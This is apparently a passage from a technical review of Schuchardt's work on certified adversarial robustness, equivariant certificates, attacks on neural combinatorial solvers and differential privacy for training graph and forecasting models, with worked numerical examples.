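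In tests on both datasets, Schuchardt and Günnemann used σ = 0.1, added a random change of length 0.1 and then rotated the clouds by up to 10 degrees. The black-box method certified almost nothing at 2 degrees, because such a rotation moves an average digit by about 0.37, and 10,000 samples at 99.9 percent confidence allow a radius of at most about 0.32. The orbit-based certificate hardly weakened as the angle grew. The tight certificate's guaranteed bound certified no sample that the orbit-based one had missed, so the simpler method is enough in practice.

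### When the answer should change

Some predictions should change when the input does. For example, rotating a molecule should also rotate the predicted forces on its atoms. This property is called equivariance, and invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. Whether a symmetry is desirable depends on the task. Rotation invariance is unsuitable for recognizing digits, for instance, because the model could not tell a 6 from a 9.

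Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore define robustness in terms of the task's symmetries. Let G be the group of transformations that preserve the meaning of an input, such as all rotations, and let g • x be the result of applying transformation g to x. A prediction f(x) is robust if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹ • f(g • x′)) ≤ δ

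for every g in G and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here d_in and d_out measure distances between inputs and between outputs, and g⁻¹ reverses g. The attacker may thus make a small change and then apply any transformation in G. Before comparing the outputs, one undoes the transformation.

Suppose that a model predicts a force of (1, 0) on an atom. After a small disturbance and a quarter turn of the molecule, it predicts (−0.05, 1). The two vectors are 1.45 apart, mostly because the force turned with the molecule. Turning the second vector back gives (1, 0.05), which is only 0.05 from the original prediction.

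Checking all transformations directly can be infeasible. One can instead obtain a guarantee by choosing a model with the same equivariances as the task and then proving its robustness in the traditional sense, without considering transformations. This is enough because such a model satisfies g⁻¹ • f(g • x′) = f(x′), so the transformation drops out of the definition.

If the proof uses randomized smoothing, both the noise and the rule for combining the outputs have to preserve the equivariance. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions preserves rotation equivariance. So does center smoothing, which predicts the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not preserve it.

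Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on force predictions for eight molecules. For displacements of up to 2 femtometres, the average bound on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. A chemical bond is roughly 100,000 femtometres long, so the guarantees cover only tiny displacements. The guarantees are mainly meant for measurement errors and errors from earlier steps of a simulation. Adding more noise extends the range but also increases the bound on the change in the forces.

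For graphs, the relevant symmetry is renumbering the nodes, which can change much of the table of links although the graph stays the same. The graph edit distance is the number of links one has to add or delete to turn one graph into another, regardless of numbering. Deciding whether this distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A certificate does not need to calculate the distance, because GNNs are equivariant to renumbering and a proof of robustness to k changed links therefore already holds for every graph within an edit distance of k.

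Schuchardt and colleagues also extended existing deterministic certificates to allow different costs for additions and deletions. Earlier versions had to assign the same cost to all permitted changes and forbid the rest. In a smoothing experiment on Cora-ML, raising the cost of adding links greatly increased the share of certified predictions, while the cost of deletions made almost no difference. They conclude that adding links is more effective at changing predictions, as earlier research on attacks had found.

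Part of this difference may come from the certificate, whose noise deleted existing links with probability 0.8 but added missing ones with probability only 0.001. A link that an attacker deleted was therefore already absent from most noisy copies of the original graph, while a link that an attacker added appeared in almost none of them. However, a deterministic certificate for attributes showed a similar pattern. If additions are the greater danger, the 2021 collective certificate helps least against the more dangerous attacks, because it loses its advantage when an attacker can add links.

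### Searching for failures

Knowing how a change affects the correct answer is also useful for attacks. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021), which Schuchardt co-wrote, tests neural networks that solve combinatorial problems. One of them, NeuroSAT, decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values for its variables makes it true.

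The formula "(a or b or not c) and (a or c)" is true whenever a is true, whatever the values of b and c. An attacker can therefore delete c from the second bracket and know that the correct label is still "satisfiable". Attacks on images can only assume that a small change leaves the correct label intact.

Changing 0.2 percent of the terms was enough to make NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Another attack targeted models for the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It adds cities only where the new shortest route is known. Five extra cities made one model's routes more than 2 percent longer than the shortest ones, while a simple traditional method comes within 2.3 percent on unaltered problems.

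Further training on attacked formulas raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50 to 54 percent on problems with 10 to 40 variables. This is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst attack, because a better search might find more failures. A certificate would give a lower limit.

### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They accept the proofs but object to how researchers present them. A certificate can hold for a wrong label, so an attacked input can have one too, and users cannot tell from the certificate whether anyone has tampered with the input.

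This limitation applies to every certificate in Schuchardt's papers. Several of the papers report certified accuracy, but calculating it requires the true labels, which are available in testing but not when the model is in use. *AGNNCert* removes the uncertainty of random sampling but has the same limitation. The limitation matters less for the molecular simulations, where the threat is measurement error rather than an attacker.

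Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users have access to certificates. Message interception has this problem, because an attacker who knows the graph and the noise settings can work out which nodes are most likely to get a message through. Another complaint is that researchers test certificates on a few standard datasets and rarely compare how much computation different approaches need. Schuchardt's papers rely heavily on such datasets, including Cora-ML, MNIST and CIFAR10, although the message-interception paper compares the method's running time with that of an earlier method.

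Cullen and colleagues argue that a partial guarantee may not be better than none, because a false sense of security may lead users to neglect other protections. They give rotations and shifts as examples of attacks that ordinary distance limits are unlikely to cover. The work on symmetry partly addresses this gap, since its guarantees for point clouds and molecules include rotations of any size. These guarantees require a task with a known symmetry and a model that respects it exactly. The second condition often fails for photographs. A quarter turn of a square image only rearranges the pixels, but other angles require interpolation, which can break a model's equivariance.

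## From robustness to differential privacy

Schuchardt kept the same main tool when he moved from robustness to privacy. Randomized smoothing, applied at prediction time, and differential privacy, applied during training, both limit how far the distribution of a random output can shift when the input changes. His dissertation covers this link.

### One inequality, two uses

The inequality that defines differential privacy can also certify a prediction. Suppose that adding noise to an input x satisfies the inequality for every altered input x′ within some limit. Let q again be the probability of the winning label on a noisy copy of x. All other labels together have probability 1 − q, and on a noisy copy of x′ they have at most

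e^ε · (1 − q) + δ.

The prediction cannot change as long as this is below one half.

For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.3, the inequality holds with ε of about 0.59 and δ of about 0.068. If q is 0.9, the total probability of the other labels can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most 0.1 · 1.80 + 0.068, or about 0.25. The winning label's probability remains at least 0.75, which matches the half-space calculation for randomized smoothing.

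The same noise also satisfies the inequality with ε of about 2.45 and δ = 0.00001, but the bound from this pair is above 1 and therefore proves nothing. A strong certificate therefore needs the whole privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues derived robustness certificates from differential privacy in 2019, but certificates based on a single pair are weaker than the best possible ones. According to Saxena and colleagues, Schuchardt's dissertation proposed certifying robustness with privacy accounting, the methods for adding up privacy loss.

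Unlike a robustness certificate, which can use the measured value of q for one particular prediction, a privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and every outcome. Training also consists of thousands of noisy steps, each of which can leak information, so much of the research on private training is about calculating the total leakage.

### Private training on graphs

The standard method for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it draws a random batch of training examples and computes each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would move the model's weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights. The limit restricts how far one example can shift the sum, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

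In a graph neural network, one node's attributes affect the gradients of all the nodes around it. If every node has at most 10 links and the network has two layers, changing one node can alter 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 gradients. Each can change by up to 2C, so the sum can shift by up to 222C, and the noise has to grow in proportion.

*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (Ayle, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by cutting the graph into small pieces. The method starts at a training node and follows random links to collect a few neighbours, never using a node in more than one piece. Changing a node's attributes then affects only one gradient and shifts the sum by at most 2C, however many layers the network has.

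Schuchardt's work on privacy began with this 2022 workshop paper. He was still researching robustness at the time. His *publications* page lists the message-interception and invariance papers from 2022 and three more robustness papers from 2023.

Ayle and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that only limits the number of links per node. The table gives each method's best score in percent, with ε at most 8 for the private methods. The score is equivalent to accuracy on these datasets.

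| Dataset | No privacy | Earlier private method | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.7 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Arxiv | 69.5 | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Flickr | 51.3 | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| Cora | 77.3 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| Citeseer | 63.7 | 22.1 | 21.7 |

The method works well on the three large graphs and poorly on the small ones. On Cora, a non-private network that ignores the links scored 47.3. A small graph yields few pieces, so each node is more likely to be in a batch, which weakens its privacy and probably explains part of the poor results. The formal guarantee is also loose, since e^8 is about 2,981. It protects the attributes of nodes but not their links.

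### Sampling and group privacy

Drawing random batches strengthens privacy because any given record is usually absent from a step. This is amplification by subsampling. If a step satisfies the privacy inequality with δ = 0 for its batch, and each record enters the batch with probability r, then the step satisfies it for the whole dataset with

ε′ = log(1 + r · (e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and r = 0.01, ε′ is only about 0.017.

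This formula is mechanism-agnostic, meaning it uses the value of ε but not the type of noise. It must therefore cover the worst mechanism with that ε, much as a black-box certificate must cover the worst classifier. In *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues developed a general way to derive mechanism-specific bounds, which also use the shape of the noise. Both approaches give the same (ε, δ) guarantee for one record under Poisson sampling, which includes each record independently, but their results differ for groups of records.

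Group privacy matters when several people's data are sensitive together, as in a family. The usual rule turns a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one person into (Kε, K · e^(Kε) · δ) for K people. With K = 16 and ε = 0.1, ε rises to 1.6 and δ grows by a factor of about 79. The rule doesn't account for how rarely a batch contains the whole group. If the group has two members and the sampling rate is 0.2, a batch contains neither of them with probability 0.8² = 0.64, exactly one with probability 2 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32, and both with probability 0.2² = 0.04.

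The proof uses a coupling, a rule that matches the random batches from a dataset D with those from its neighbour D′. Suppose D contains two records that D′ lacks. The simplest approach pairs each batch from D with a similar batch from D′, bounds the privacy loss for each pair and averages the bounds. Schuchardt and colleagues found that this can give much weaker guarantees than existing methods, even with the best possible pairing, because it bounds each pair by its own worst case.

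They therefore sort the batches by the number of group members they contain. They draw a batch with neither member, then add one member and then the other, which gives three batches that each differ from the next by one record. They keep these batches together and bound the loss for the whole mixture. For Gaussian noise, the problem becomes a comparison between two distributions on a line:

0.64 · N(0, σ²) + 0.32 · N(1, σ²) + 0.04 · N(2, σ²) and N(0, σ²).

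N(m, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean m, and the unit of length is the largest shift that one record can cause. A mean of 2 represents a batch that contains both members. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is the best possible without more information about the data or the function that the noise protects.

A privacy accountant, which computes the total privacy loss over many steps, can use such a pair of distributions directly. One calculation used noise with σ = 5, a sampling rate of 0.001 and a privacy limit of ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁶. For groups of 16, the new analysis allowed over 1,000 training steps, while applying the usual group rule to the best bound for one person allowed fewer than 100. With this much noise and such a low sampling rate, the two methods differ little for a single step, but the difference grows with more steps. An experiment with the MNIST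 digits showed that the additional steps can make a model much more accurate.

The framework covers several other sampling schemes and types of noise. In some proofs, Schuchardt and colleagues let the attacker see which parts of the data the method selected, an idea they borrow from hierarchical smoothing. Users still have to decide how to sort the batches, because the paper gives no automatic procedure.

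### Forecasting from overlapping windows

Standard DP-SGD guarantees assume that a dataset consists of separate records, but forecasting models train on long time series, such as the hourly readings of traffic sensors. At each step, the training program picks some of the series and cuts a window of consecutive values from each. It splits each window into a context, which the model takes as input, and a forecast, which the model learns to predict.

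These windows overlap, so one sensitive value can appear in many of them. Treating each window as a separate record underestimates the leak because it ignores the other windows that contain the value, while assuming that every window contains the value overestimates it. In the 2025 forecasting paper, Schuchardt and colleagues calculate the actual probabilities.

Let L be the length of a series, L_C the length of the context and L_F the length of the forecast. A random window contains a given value with probability at most

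r = (L_C + L_F) / (L − L_F + 1).

With a context of 168 hours, a forecast of 24 hours and a series of 1,943 hours, r is 192/1,920 = 0.1. If the program also picks 32 of 320 series at each step, it picks the series that contains the value with probability 0.1. If it takes one window from each series it picks, the value is exposed with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 per step.

A program could also go through the series in a fixed order, using each once per epoch (one pass through the data). Picking series at random puts every series at some risk in all ten steps of an epoch, but it gave the stronger privacy guarantee after one epoch and after ten. Schuchardt and colleagues also compared taking one window from each of many series with taking several windows from fewer series. For a single step, taking several windows was better in part of the range of ε, but over 100 steps, one window per series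 was better throughout the range they tested.

Adding noise to the windows themselves can reduce the exposure further if one person can change each value by only a limited amount, such as one in a daily count of patients. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to that amount, the probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0038, because the noisy value could often have come from either version of the data.

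To test whether models with such guarantees are still useful, Schuchardt and colleagues trained four types of network on three datasets and measured the error of the predicted probability distributions. On the traffic data, the recurrent network DeepAR had an error of 0.124 without privacy and 0.157 with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁷. At these settings, all four networks had lower errors than a non-private baseline that repeats the seasonal pattern (0.251), though iTransformer's error rose from 0.135 to 0.211.

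These figures are for protecting a single value in a single series. The theory also covers longer events, and protecting 14 consecutive hours in the example above would raise r only slightly, to 205/1,920. But if a person's data are scattered over 14 separate hours, every window might contain one of them, and only the random choice of series still helps. The guarantee also does not prevent a forecast from revealing values in the series the model reads to make it. For this case, the paper adds noise to the model's input at prediction time, as randomized smoothing does.

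### Accounting for correlated noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step, and the errors build up during training. Matrix mechanisms instead correlate the noise across steps so that part of it cancels out later, which can make the model more accurate at the same level of privacy.

Schuchardt and Kalinin study these mechanisms together with random allocation, which assigns each record to one of b batches at random and reuses the same batches in every epoch. Poisson sampling is often impractical for large datasets and leaves out about 37 percent of the records in an epoch. They criticize the common practice of training on shuffled data while reporting the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

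Random allocation is easier to use but harder to analyse. A record in the third batch cannot also be in the fourth, so the steps are not independent and their privacy losses cannot simply be added up. The correlated noise links the steps further. The only earlier accountant for this combination estimates the privacy loss by drawing many random outcomes (Monte Carlo sampling). Its guarantee holds only with high probability, unless the training algorithm sometimes refuses to return a result. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to δ, so proving a guarantee for δ = 10⁻⁸ takes 100,000 times as many as for δ = 10⁻³.

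Schuchardt and Kalinin give two deterministic methods. One uses the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions by averaging the ratio of their probabilities raised to a power α. For b = 100 and α = 10, a direct calculation would add 10²⁰ terms. When the matrix that defines the correlation has nonzero entries only near its diagonal, dynamic programming avoids this by reusing partial results. For ordinary DP-SGD, the running time is proportional to b · α², whereas that of an earlier method by Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld grows exponentially in α. For other matrices, the method ignores weak correlations and adds a correction that keeps the bound valid.

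The other method, conditional composition, sets aside rare outcomes that reveal a lot about which batch contains a given record. It adds their probability to δ and uses a standard accountant for the remaining outcomes, which reveal little.

Schuchardt and Kalinin compared how much noise each method requires for a given ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Rényi method nearly matched the Monte Carlo estimates when ε was above roughly 2 to 4. For ε of 1 or less, conditional composition was tighter, especially with many small batches. It gave little benefit for ordinary DP-SGD over several epochs.

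For DP-SGD with independent noise, Feldman and Shenfeld's methods are tighter than those of Schuchardt and Kalinin. The earlier one is slightly tighter, and the 2026 one matches the Monte Carlo estimates almost exactly. However, the 2026 method relies on each possible batch affecting a different step, which correlated noise prevents.

The new methods are not always faster than Monte Carlo sampling. In a test with 1,000 steps and 100 batches per epoch, Monte Carlo was slower once δ fell below 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 steps, the first run of conditional composition took longer than Monte Carlo even at δ = 10⁻⁷, although later runs with different amounts of noise were much faster.

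Schuchardt's *publications* page lists two more privacy papers from 2026. One is about the privacy gained from randomly cropping images, and the other gives error bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (a type of neural network) trained with correlated noise.

### Certifying the whole training process

The 2024 results on groups also apply to robustness. An attacker who adds or removes R training examples changes the data in the same way as a group of R people joining or leaving the dataset. A bound on what a trained model reveals about the group therefore also limits how much the attacker can influence the model. Saxena and colleagues use this to certify models trained with DP-SGD, and add noise to the test input to cover backdoor attacks, which alter both the training data and the input. A privacy accountant combines the guarantees for training and testing.

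The attacker might, for example, add three examples and remove seven, or only add ten. Saxena and colleagues analyse each split separately, which requires R + 1 calculations but gives a stronger certificate than a single bound for all splits. On MNIST and CIFAR10, their method certified more correct predictions under poisoning than an earlier method based on Rényi divergence. They also found that the earlier analysis did not account for how changing more examples can shift the gradients further, so they derived a corrected version for comparison.

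Their framework also covers deep partition aggregation, which divides the training data among N separate models. Changing R examples can affect at most R of these models. If the noise on the test input has the privacy profile δ(ε), the combined profile is

R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ(ε).

For 10 changed examples and 100 models, the value is 0.1 + 0.9 · δ(ε), so the changed training data alone contribute a probability of 0.1.

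The DP-SGD certificate requires many training runs to estimate how often the resulting models agree on a label. It applies to the most common label among these models rather than to any single model's output. Saxena and colleagues expect such guarantees to make machine learning safer in security-critical applications, but acknowledge that the guarantees can reduce accuracy and increase computation.

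### What privacy guarantees can hide

In the impact statement of their 2025 forecasting paper, Schuchardt and colleagues present their work as a way to reduce the harm machine learning can do to society. They write that it provably rules out "any form of membership inference or reconstruction attack", meaning attempts to find out whether a record was in the training data or to recover its contents. Differential privacy guarantees less than that. Even if δ is zero, someone who initially considers two neighbouring datasets equally likely can become up to 62 percent certain of the right one at ε = 0.5, and up to 88 percent at ε = 2.

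Schuchardt and Kalinin warn that people may present differential privacy as equivalent to encryption, although it offers only probabilistic protection. In practice, developers usually train with ε above 1. Schuchardt and Kalinin consider such values useful for comparing the privacy of different models but too high to provide strong protection in absolute terms. A company could still "privacy-wash" a model by advertising that it used differential privacy, and non-experts would find it hard to judge the claim from ε and δ.

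They also point out that a correct proof does not protect against errors in the software or its numerical calculations. Matrix mechanisms may be especially prone to such errors because they are more complicated than DP-SGD. Privacy audits, which test a trained model or its training procedure for leaks, could reveal these errors, but the auditing software may also have faults.
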